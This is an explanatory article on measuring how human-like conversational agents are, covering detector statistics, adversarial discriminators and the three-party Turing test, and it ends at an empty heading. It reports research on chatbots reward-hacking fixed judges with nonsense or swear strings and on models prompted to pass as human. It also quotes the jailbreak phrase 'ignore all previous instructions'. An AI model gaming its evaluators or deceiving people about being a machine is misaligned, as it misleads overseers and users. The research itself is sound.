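# AI-text detection as a measure of human-likeness in conversational agents

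## What it means to measure human-likeness

A conversational agent is a program that exchanges messages with people, or that plays a person in an exchange with another program. Examples include customer-service chatbots, AI companions and the simulated patients that medical students practise on. An agent's human-likeness is how closely its messages resemble those that people write in the same situation. Researchers cannot observe this resemblance directly, so they usually mix the agent's messages with messages from people, ask a judge to tell them apart, and count how often the judge is right. They consider the agent more human-like when the judge's accuracy is closer to chance.

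Suppose a team builds an agent that answers posts on an internet forum. The team mixes 500 of the agent's replies with 500 by forum members, removes the names and asks a judge to label each one "human" or "machine". Guessing would get about half of them right. If the judge labels 900 correctly, the agent is easy to spot, but if the judge gets only 510 right, the team will probably report that its agent writes like a person. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used this design with equal numbers of human and machine-written social media replies. They trained a classifier on part of the collection, tested it on the rest, and took accuracy near 50% as a sign of successful mimicry.

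The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something an experiment could settle. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts that his proposal began as a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman who are out of sight. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the place of one of them. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator must say which partner is human. Critics have called the test too easy because human judges are fallible, and too hard because the machine has to deceive while the person need only be honest. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) sets aside the dispute about intelligence and describes the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other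 party noticing. This is roughly what human-likeness scores are meant to measure.

### Who or what does the judging

The judge may be a person talking live with the agent, a person reading a transcript, or a program. Each has different information to judge from, which causes much of the disagreement between published scores.

A live human judge chooses the questions and can follow up on a strange reply or drop a dull line of questioning. In the three-party form of the test, the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and then picks which one is human. Jones and Bergen define the machine's win rate as the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine; the judge's accuracy is the remaining share. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, given a persona to play, reached 73%.

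A person who reads a transcript cannot ask their own questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared readers with interrogators, using 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while 109 students who read the same conversations were right 48.6% of the time. The students came from a different population than the interrogators, so being unable to ask questions may not explain the whole drop.

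Human judges' accuracy also depends on what they know beforehand. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-made text, images and voices, and found that accuracy mostly clustered around chance. In one of those studies, which concerned chat and had only 21 participants, people were right 52% of the time without warning and 85% when they knew in advance that their partner might be an AI. Experience also helps. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. A finding that people could not tell is therefore incomplete without details of who the judges were and what they expected.

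A discriminator is a classifier that researchers train to separate one agent's messages from human ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the general procedure. The researcher labels the two samples, pools and shuffles them, splits the pool in two, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. A discriminator cannot ask questions, and it may be given each message without its context. But it is trained on a large number of labelled examples from the agent being tested, and no human judge in these experiments has had that training.

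An AI-text detector is also a classifier, but it is general-purpose, often commercial, and trained on machine-written text from many sources. Its training data may not include text from the agent in question, or any chat messages at all. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made them look more human. Liang's team traced much of the problem to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The detectors classified predictable prose as machine-written, and people writing in a second language often write predictably. Another group built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays and reported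 near-perfect separation of human and machine text, with no such bias. Both results can be true, because a detector's accuracy depends on the kind of text it is tested on as well as on the detector itself.

Because human judges are slow and expensive, many researchers now prompt a large language model (an LLM judge) to rate or compare texts instead. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work through conversation, the LLM judge's ratings of naturalness agreed well with human ratings of 360 dialogues (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4 was right on only 36.4% of the 500 transcripts when it read them one at a time, which is well below chance, and on 58% when it read 50 in series and could see its earlier verdicts. In *MirrorBench*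 (2026), Hathidara, Yu and colleagues found that changing only the judge model moved one realism score for the same agent from about 0.45 to 0.81 on a scale of 0 to 1. An LLM judge can be a reasonable substitute for human judges, but researchers need to check its ratings against human ratings on the task at hand.

### What an accuracy figure can prove

The mathematics is short, and it explains why high and low accuracy are not equally informative.

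In a given situation, each possible message has some probability of being written by a person. H is the distribution of these probabilities, and M is the corresponding distribution for the agent. The total variation distance (TV) between H and M is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of messages. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no message could come from both.

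Take a case in which only length matters. People keep 70% of their replies under ten words, the agent keeps 40% of its replies that short, and the replies differ in no other way. Then TV is 0.3. The best a judge can do is to call every short reply human and every long one machine, which is right for 70% of the human replies and 60% of the agent's. With equal numbers of each, that makes 65%. In general, for balanced classes,

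best possible accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

Schnell explains that an ideal judge attributes each message to the source more likely to have produced it, so it errs only when the less likely source was the true one. Summed over all messages, the probability of error is half the overlap between the two distributions, or (1 − TV)/2, where TV is their total variation distance. This is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve from the messages alone.

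The formula limits how accurate any judge can be, so an observed accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance. If a judge is right 75% of the time on fresh messages, TV is at least 0.5, give or take sampling error. When a judge is right only 50% of the time, the distributions may be identical, or they may differ in ways the judge did not notice.

Accuracy well below 50% can also be evidence that human and machine text differ. Reversing every verdict would raise GPT-4's 36.4% to 63.6%, so the human and machine transcripts in that sample did differ. Similarly, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73%, so interrogators would have caught it in 73% of rounds if they had made the opposite choice each time. That win rate is evidence that the machine was both persuasive and distinguishable from humans.

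A weak judge can produce a flattering 50%, as Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*. They used data simple enough to compute the best possible accuracy exactly, which was 65%. A neural network with too few training examples scored 50%, as did one with roughly enough data but too few internal units. Bischoff and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a low figure can get one by putting little effort into the classifier.

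High accuracy does not prove that an imitation is crude. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One model's images looked clearly better, but a classifier perfectly separated both models' images from the real ones. Similarly, an agent that ended every message with a full stop, on a platform where nobody does, would have a TV near 1, but its users might find it perfectly natural. TV counts all differences, including those that no person would notice or mind.

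Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. Most classifiers give each text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

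Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At any threshold, the share of machine texts caught is at most the share of human texts flagged plus TV, and the share caught can never exceed 1. The right-hand side is the area under the highest curve that satisfies both limits. The two measures have different scales, as a few values show.

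| TV | Best possible accuracy | Highest AUROC the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 |

An accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.87 may therefore describe the same gap, and a reader who compares them directly will think the second agent much easier to detect. The bound also gives the minimum TV for an observed AUROC. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) built a human-likeness score from conversational traits and tested it on 146 dialogues from a separate study of cancer communication. The score separated human from AI dialogues with an AUROC of 0.907, which requires a TV of at least 0.57. An AUROC near 0.5 is as ambiguous as an accuracy near 50%, because it can mean either that the model is faithful or that the classifier failed to learn the relevant differences (*Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, 2026).

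All of this assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts, which is rare outside the laboratory. Schnell gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine texts and 95% of human texts. If half the texts come from machines, the detector is right about 95% of the texts it flags as machine-written, but if only 1% come from machines, that share falls to about 16%.

It also wrongly assumes that there is one distribution H to compare with. A schoolchild taking an exam writes differently from a novelist on the fifteenth draft, and an agent's output changes with its prompt and version. Hathidara and colleagues make a similar point about conversation, that what sounds realistic in open-ended chat may be unrealistic from someone searching for information. A score for "human-likeness" has no definite meaning without a specified group of people and situation.

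### How many messages, how many judgements

An agent can be hard to detect from a single message but easy to detect from many. Suppose a judge classifies 60% of single messages correctly, which many papers would call a good result for the agent. If the judge sees 25 independent messages from one source, the majority of its verdicts will be correct with a probability of about 85%. With 101 messages, the probability is about 98%.

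Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved more generally that if the distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, so enough text always makes detection possible. This is consistent with the result of Sadasivan and colleagues, who stressed how hard detection becomes as models improve. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that their pessimistic result leaves out the number and length of the texts available.

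The rise from 60% to 85% assumes that messages are independent. Messages from one conversation share a topic and a writer, and a judge who misreads the first may misread the next for the same reason, so real gains will usually be smaller. Rathi and colleagues found that their student readers did worse on longer transcripts, probably because the original interrogators could stop once they felt sure, so the harder cases ran longer.

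Accuracy near 50% on a small number of messages is also weak evidence that a judge can't identify the agent. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the accuracy of a guessing judge varies around 1/2 with a variance of about 1/(4n), where n is the number of test messages. If a judge labels 100 messages and gets exactly 50 right, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval around the result runs from roughly 40% to 60%. The result is consistent with guessing, but also with a long-run accuracy of 58%, which would let the judge identify the agent quite reliably over a long correspondence.

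By their formula for statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference that exists, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% will register as better than chance about 64% of the time, given 100 messages and the usual 5% significance level. At a true accuracy of 55%, the figure is about 26%. Small studies are thus biased towards concluding that the agent passed. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) collected 1,999 judgements of paired documents, one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. Judges picked the unwarned writer's document as the human one 45.87% of the time, with a 95% interval from 43.70% to 48.06%. The sample was large enough to show this four-point departure from chance, which would have been indistinguishable from noise in a sample of 100.

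A result that is "not significantly different from chance" does not establish equivalence. To claim equivalence, a team should say in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, perhaps five points either way, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. This takes nearly 400 judgements even if the judge scores exactly 50%, and more if the same few people supply many of the judgements. Jones and Bergen recognise this difficulty and add a check in which their interrogators also faced ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won only 23% of its rounds. This rules out interrogators clicking at random, but does not show that they could have noticed a small difference.

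*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Whether the score measures human-likeness

Better statistics cannot show what a human-likeness score measures. Psychologists long ago faced the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe personality directly to check the results. They call the solution construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. Bean and colleagues distinguish several components of construct validity, but three questions cover most of what matters for human-likeness scores.

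If several instruments or judges measure the same property, their results should correlate. This requirement is called convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, along with discriminant validity, the requirement that a score not track unrelated properties. Hasan and colleagues offer a good test case because they used several judges on the same 557 Turing test games. The live human judges were right in 54.6% of the games, and GPT-5, reading both conversations in each game, was right in 64.8%. A simple classifier that used GPT-5's ratings of 32 conversational traits reached 77.5%, although it saw one conversation at a time and could not compare the two in a game. The traits came from these same games, which may inflate its accuracy slightly. Judged by the humans' accuracy, the machines were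 close to passing, but the classifier's accuracy implies that their conversations differed from human ones with a TV of at least 0.5.

Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. Rathi and colleagues found that their student readers gave the same verdict as the original interrogator only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Judges who misjudge different conversations are probably responding to different things.

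A human-likeness score may not predict how well a user simulator does its job. A user simulator is a model that plays the human user, so that developers can test or train an assistant without recruiting real ones. It should sound like a user and also want what the user wanted. Hathidara and colleagues gave simulators either a full description of a real user's intent and manner or just a short topic phrase. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the simulator, on a collection of search conversations, the judge preferred the simulated user to the real one in 62% of comparisons under the full description and in 84% under the topic phrase. Similarity to the real user's side of the conversation fell slightly, from 0.213 to 0.189. A developer who chose a simulator by the judge's preference alone could therefore get one that sounds human but pursues different goals from the real user's.

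A measure that works well on agents built for other purposes may stop working once developers optimise for it. Reward hacking means raising the score a model trains on without improving what the score is meant to measure. A judge with fixed biases makes this more likely. If it rates text with typing errors as more human, for example, an agent can learn to make typing errors. The usual safeguard is to use a judge that played no part in training, as in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), where 360 human participants assessed simulators that had learned from an LLM judge's scores.

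### Human-likeness and safety

Safety is separate from human-likeness. It depends on the harm an agent does or prevents, which a judge does not observe when labeling messages "human" or "machine". A simulated patient used to train clinicians and a program that poses as a relative in urgent need of money could get the same human-likeness score. An agent that nobody would mistake for a person can still give dangerous medical advice.

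Human-likeness is still a sensible goal for some agents. Hasan and colleagues list role-play, communication training and patient simulation, where a trainee who practises on an unrealistic partner may learn the wrong lessons. User simulators also need to be realistic. Hathidara and colleagues observe that a model told simply to act as a user tends to be wordy and too cooperative, which can distort any evaluation that relies on it. Pagan and colleagues are concerned with social scientists who populate simulated online communities with language models. These researchers need the posts to resemble real ones, or they learn little about real communities. In all these cases the people in charge know that the agent is a machine and want it to resemble a human for a purpose they have chosen.

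Human-likeness becomes a contested goal when people do not know they are talking to a machine, or when the agent takes over a role that people used to fill. Jones and Bergen treat a high win rate partly as a measure of the ability to deceive, and warn that systems with this ability could be used for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money, secrets or access) and for spreading misinformation. They also expect such systems to replace people in economic and social roles. Whether that replacement is a benefit or a harm depends a good deal on the role, and on whether the person being served would have preferred a human.

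## Early neural chatbots scored by trained discriminators, 2017 to 2021

Researchers first scored chatbots by classifier accuracy because it was faster and cheaper than paying people to rate replies. By the mid-2010s, neural networks could learn to converse from large collections of film subtitles or tweets, and a developer might train too many versions of a network for people to rate them all.

### Why word overlap failed

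Many teams borrowed a metric called BLEU from machine translation. BLEU compares a machine's sentence with one that a person wrote for the same input. For each length n from one to four words, it takes P_n, the share of the machine's n-word sequences that also occur in the human sentence. It then combines the four shares and multiplies by b, a penalty for sentences that are too short:

BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4).

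Scoring by word overlap is reasonable for translation, because two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, but two good replies to the same message may share none. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. In the recorded conversation, the friend refuses and wants to do something active. A chatbot that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing has replied sensibly, but its BLEU score is 0. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, call this the one-to-many nature of dialogue. Collecting enough human replies to cover all the good answers is impractical.

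Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. BLEU-4 scores had a rank correlation with the volunteers' ratings of 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, and the Ubuntu figure was not significantly different from zero. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95. The volunteers therefore largely agreed on which replies were good, but BLEU-4 was a poor predictor of their ratings.

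Liu and colleagues suggested training a model to evaluate chatbot replies, either by predicting human ratings or by distinguishing the replies from human ones. They warned that training a good evaluator might be no easier than building a good chatbot.

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) presented ADEM, a network that learned to predict human ratings. Training such a network requires a large set of rated replies. A discriminator can be trained without ratings, because researchers already know which replies came from people and which came from the machine.

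### The first discriminators

Researchers called the second route adversarial evaluation, after generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had used it in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* to evaluate models that filled in the missing ends of sentences, mostly from novels. They trained two classifiers to distinguish the completed sentences from the originals. For their better model, a simple classifier that ignored word order was correct about 72% of the time, while a neural network that read the words in sequence was correct about 86%. The measured gap between human and machine text depended heavily on the choice of classifier.

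Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, applied the method to Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggested short answers to emails. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading individual emails, so an automatic judge was especially attractive. They left the model unchanged and took emails it had not trained on. They kept the person's answer to half of these emails and used the model's answer for the other half. A second network then learned to label each answer as human or machine, given the email. This network was right 62.5% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.25 between human and machine answers.

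To see what the discriminator had learned, Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 machine answers to each of 100 donated emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score. Longer answers scored much higher, even when they were incoherent. Length was a real weakness of Smart Reply, whose answers differed in length from human ones, but the discriminator relied on it too heavily. Among answers of equal length, it gave higher scores to less common wording, such as "Ya" rather than "Yes". Optimising for this score might have produced long, rambling emails.

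Kannan and Vinyals acknowledged that they had no evidence that people would give better ratings to a model that fooled the discriminator more often. They also noted that their discriminator had more difficulty with replies sampled at random from the model's probabilities than with replies from a search for the most likely wording, although in practice people usually found that some search improved the replies.

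### Testing the judge

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) used discriminators to train and evaluate chatbots. In training, a chatbot replied to lines from film subtitles, a discriminator estimated the probability that a person had written each reply, and the chatbot learned to raise that probability. Training on this reward alone became unstable within hours, so they mixed in ordinary training on human replies.

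For evaluation, they trained a separate classifier, the evaluator. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) later gave a good reason for this separation in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, arguing that a discriminator trained alongside a chatbot may look accurate only because the chatbot is poor, and that what the discriminator learns may apply only to that chatbot.

Li and colleagues defined adversarial success as the share of cases in which the chatbot fools the evaluator, calculated as 1 minus the evaluator's accuracy. With equal numbers of human and machine dialogues, it is 0 if the evaluator is always right and 0.5 if the evaluator does no better than guessing. Because a useless evaluator also produces 0.5, Li and colleagues tested evaluators on four tasks for which they knew in advance how a perfect evaluator would perform. The last two columns below show how random guessing would score.

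| What the evaluator must separate | Perfect accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues from other human dialogues | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Machine dialogues from other machine dialogues | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Human dialogues from dialogues of random lines | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues from the same dialogues with the true reply skipped | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Suppose the third control uses 500 real dialogues and 500 made of random lines. If the evaluator correctly labels 400 real dialogues and 380 random ones, its accuracy is 78% and adversarial success is 0.22. Adversarial success should be 0 here because a reliable evaluator would never mistake random lines for real dialogue, so the error on this control is 0.22. The evaluator reliability error is the average error over the four controls.

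Guessing gives a reliability error of 0.25. The four evaluators that Li and colleagues tried did only somewhat better, with errors between 0.152 and 0.232, and the one they used for their main results had an error of 0.193. Any classifier should get about 50% on the first two controls, since there is nothing to detect. These controls can reveal a faulty set-up, such as the same dialogue appearing in the training and test data, but not a weak evaluator. If nearly all the error came from the other two controls, the evaluator used for the main results was right on them only about 61% of the time.

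The same type of evaluator was correct about 90% of the time on dialogues from the best adversarially trained chatbot, and 95% of the time on those from a standard chatbot that always chose the most likely next word. It was probably much better at detecting bland machine wording than at checking whether a reply fitted the conversation.

When the standard chatbot sampled its words at random, its adversarial success rose from 0.049 to 0.372, far above the 0.098 of the best adversarially trained chatbot. But the sampled replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical, and one consisted largely of the word "objects". A person might well reply "I don't know", but a chatbot that overuses such replies is easy to detect. Sampling may have scored well because it removed that clue by making the replies more varied, whether or not they made sense.

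To check for this problem, Li and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier could separate machine replies from human replies picked at random from other conversations. Higher accuracy is better because a chatbot's replies should not look like random lines. Accuracy was 95% for the best adversarially trained chatbot but only 68% for replies generated by sampling.

Human judges also compared an adversarially trained chatbot with an earlier system on 200 items. They preferred the new chatbot's single replies in 62% of cases and the earlier system's in 18%, with ties in the rest. This result supports the training method but provides little evidence about adversarial success as a metric. The judges chose the better reply rather than the more human one, and they did not rate the sampled replies that had scored highest on that metric.

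### Discriminators and people disagree

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, tested how well people and a discriminator could tell real replies from random replacements. They trained the discriminator on about 3.3 million short passages from films, subtitles and telephone calls, then had 137 people label 900 such passages, with three people per passage. Depending on the source, people were right 64% to 68% of the time and the discriminator 58% to 74%.

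In a second experiment, a simple chatbot wrote the false replies. People's accuracy fell to between 47% and 52%, while the discriminator scored 57% on telephone calls, 63% on films and 70% on subtitles. Bruni and Fernández measured agreement between the discriminator and the majority of the human judges with Fleiss' π, which is interpreted like kappa. It was −0.13 for telephone calls, 0.06 for films and 0.13 for subtitles, so people were mostly not using the cues that gave the discriminator its advantage.

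The discriminator may not be solely responsible for these results. The test had only 30 chatbot replies per collection, so the 57% on telephone calls could easily be due to chance. People also agreed little with one another, with agreement values between 0.18 and 0.26, and no judge can agree closely with a majority verdict that is mostly noise. In addition, the discriminator had trained on random replies rather than a chatbot's. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020) reports that a classifier trained this way was poor at separating human replies from generated ones, because the generated replies were relevant enough to outscore random ones.

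A discriminator's scores may differ from people's judgments of individual replies but still match their judgment of which chatbot is better. *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (2017) compared two versions of a chatbot, one of which had been trained against a discriminator. People preferred that version's answers on 70% of the lines, and the discriminator scored them higher on 62%. This is weak support because that version had been trained to score well with the same discriminator.

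### Nonsense that scores well

A fixed judge can also be exploited. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021), in *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue Systems*, warn that any trained judge may overfit to the subject matter of its training data or to the method used to produce its examples of bad replies. Judges that predict ratings have the same weakness. Sai and colleagues found that ADEM gave good human replies an average of 2.75 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the same average when the word order was reversed. Repeating the conversation scored 3.03.

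Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for such failures automatically in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*. They trained a chatbot to maximise its score from a human-versus-machine classifier and found that it could score highly with nonsense. When asked why anything exists, an early version produced a garbled pseudo-biblical sentence about Jesus and his brother.

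Gao and colleagues' remedy was to repeat the attack in rounds, each time training the chatbot to fool the current judge and then training the judge to detect the chatbot's new replies. Unlike in an ordinary generative adversarial network, they reset the chatbot to its original state before each attack, so that it did not get stuck producing broken English, and trained the judge on replies from all earlier rounds, so that it could still detect old attacks. They also made the attacks more varied by combining the judge's score with that of a second classifier, which checked whether a reply fitted its context. After about 30 rounds, the judge's accuracy stayed above 75%.

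They then compared this judge with an ordinary classifier on replies from several sources, including the language models DialoGPT and GPT-3. Neither judge had been trained on GPT-3's replies.

| Source of the machine replies | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lines copied from the conversation | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| DialoGPT, most likely words | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, sampled words | 45.8% | 69.5% |
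| The most successful attacking chatbot | 51.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, most likely words | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, sampled words | 46.0% | 62.6% |

The new judge was more accurate in every case except copied lines, where the difference was small. Sampled replies were the hardest to detect, as they had been for Li and colleagues.

Even after the improvement, a chatbot could be trained to exploit the judge. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained a different chatbot to maximise the judge's score. On PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters, the chatbot ended up replying to everything with the same string of swear words, asterisks and exclamation marks. The judge scored this string at 0.813 on a scale of 0 to 1, and real human replies at 0.0024. The judge was trained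 on Reddit, so it may have worked poorly on PersonaChat even before the attack. This is a clear case of reward hacking, and Deriu and colleagues knew of no remedy.

### Which safeguards survived

These failures had all been published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some later studies still trained a new judge for each system and added a human check. *DIAL* (2025), a forerunner of the retrained discriminators of 2026, trained a separate discriminator for each user simulator and asked people to pick the real session in each of 100 pairs per simulator.

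Tests with known answers did not become standard. Sai and colleagues adapted them for ADEM, and Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA as a weak opponent serves a similar purpose. But Yeh and colleagues assessed 23 dialogue metrics in 2021 by their correlation with human ratings. This method can miss serious faults, because the rated replies come mostly from working chatbots and seldom include the absurd ones that an optimiser might find. The metrics that Deriu and colleagues attacked had correlated well with human ratings, yet all except Gao and colleagues' judge gave high scores to text copied straight from the conversation. Testing the metrics on copied replies would have exposed this fault without new data or human raters.

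## The three-party Turing test with live human judges

A chatbot can learn to exploit a fixed discriminator, but a live interrogator can change their line of questioning as soon as an answer looks odd. Jones and Bergen's experiment let interrogators do this. The 2025 preprint reported the 73% win rate mentioned earlier, and *PNAS* published the work in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), with an additional study of longer conversations.

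### The experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human witness and the machine at the same time on a split screen. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median conversation had eight messages.

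Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules, a description of the interface and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they also asked it to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the plain prompt, and used ELIZA as a weak baseline. They had picked the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the persona results come from the best of several attempts.

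The table gives win rates, and the 95% intervals in the last column follow from the published counts of wins and losses.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 28–44% |
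| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 15–30% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% and the model's was not. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed easily, winning significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups. LLaMa's pass is less secure. It won 45% of 108 games against students, which is compatible with a long-run rate from about 36% to 55%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 42% of 76 games on Prolific, but the sample was too small for this to be significantly below 50%.

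Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations, which had a median of 22 messages. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance. It was well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached on Prolific, but either the new model or the longer time limit could explain the difference. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, whose win rate on the same platform and with the same persona fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. This drop could easily be chance, but the extra time may also have helped interrogators a little.

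Newer models have since replaced all of these, and much of the evidence on the newer ones comes from other test designs. For example, *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but used language models rather than people as judges.

### What the interrogators relied on

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's games, only 12% of interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%), though many could cite only a gut feeling.

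Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Few people did this, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models train on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which makes descriptions of them easy to imitate.

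Interrogators were also right more often when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A large language model can answer far more questions than most people can, so to pass it has to respond to some of them as if it couldn't. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed rude or sarcastic and they did not expect rudeness from an AI. They were comparing the witnesses with their idea of a machine as well as their idea of a person.

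The students were better interrogators than the Prolific participants with all but one of the strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang or the lunch spots on campus. Age, chatbot use and self-reported knowledge of language models did not consistently predict accuracy.

### The effect of the persona

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reject the conclusion that the prompt, rather than the model, passed the test, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, whose rules a programmer wrote by hand. Without any prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, so that it needed no special prompt. But in UC San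 Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Bergen concedes that the models may be better at appearing human than at working out what that takes.

These are good reasons to accept that GPT-4.5 can pass, but its 73% win rate depends on the prompt, since it scored 36% under different instructions. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones), students read transcripts of conversations with GPT-4o under several prompts. They judged it to be human 84% of the time when the prompt asked for informal writing with spelling mistakes, 64% when it asked for a sarcastic and moody manner, and 30% when it only told the model to persuade the interrogator that it was human. The choice of judges also seems to matter, since LLaMa scored 45% with students and 65% on Prolific. Ranking two models by win rate therefore requires using the same prompt and judges for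 both, and even then the ranking may change with another prompt.

### Why 73% is not "more human than human"

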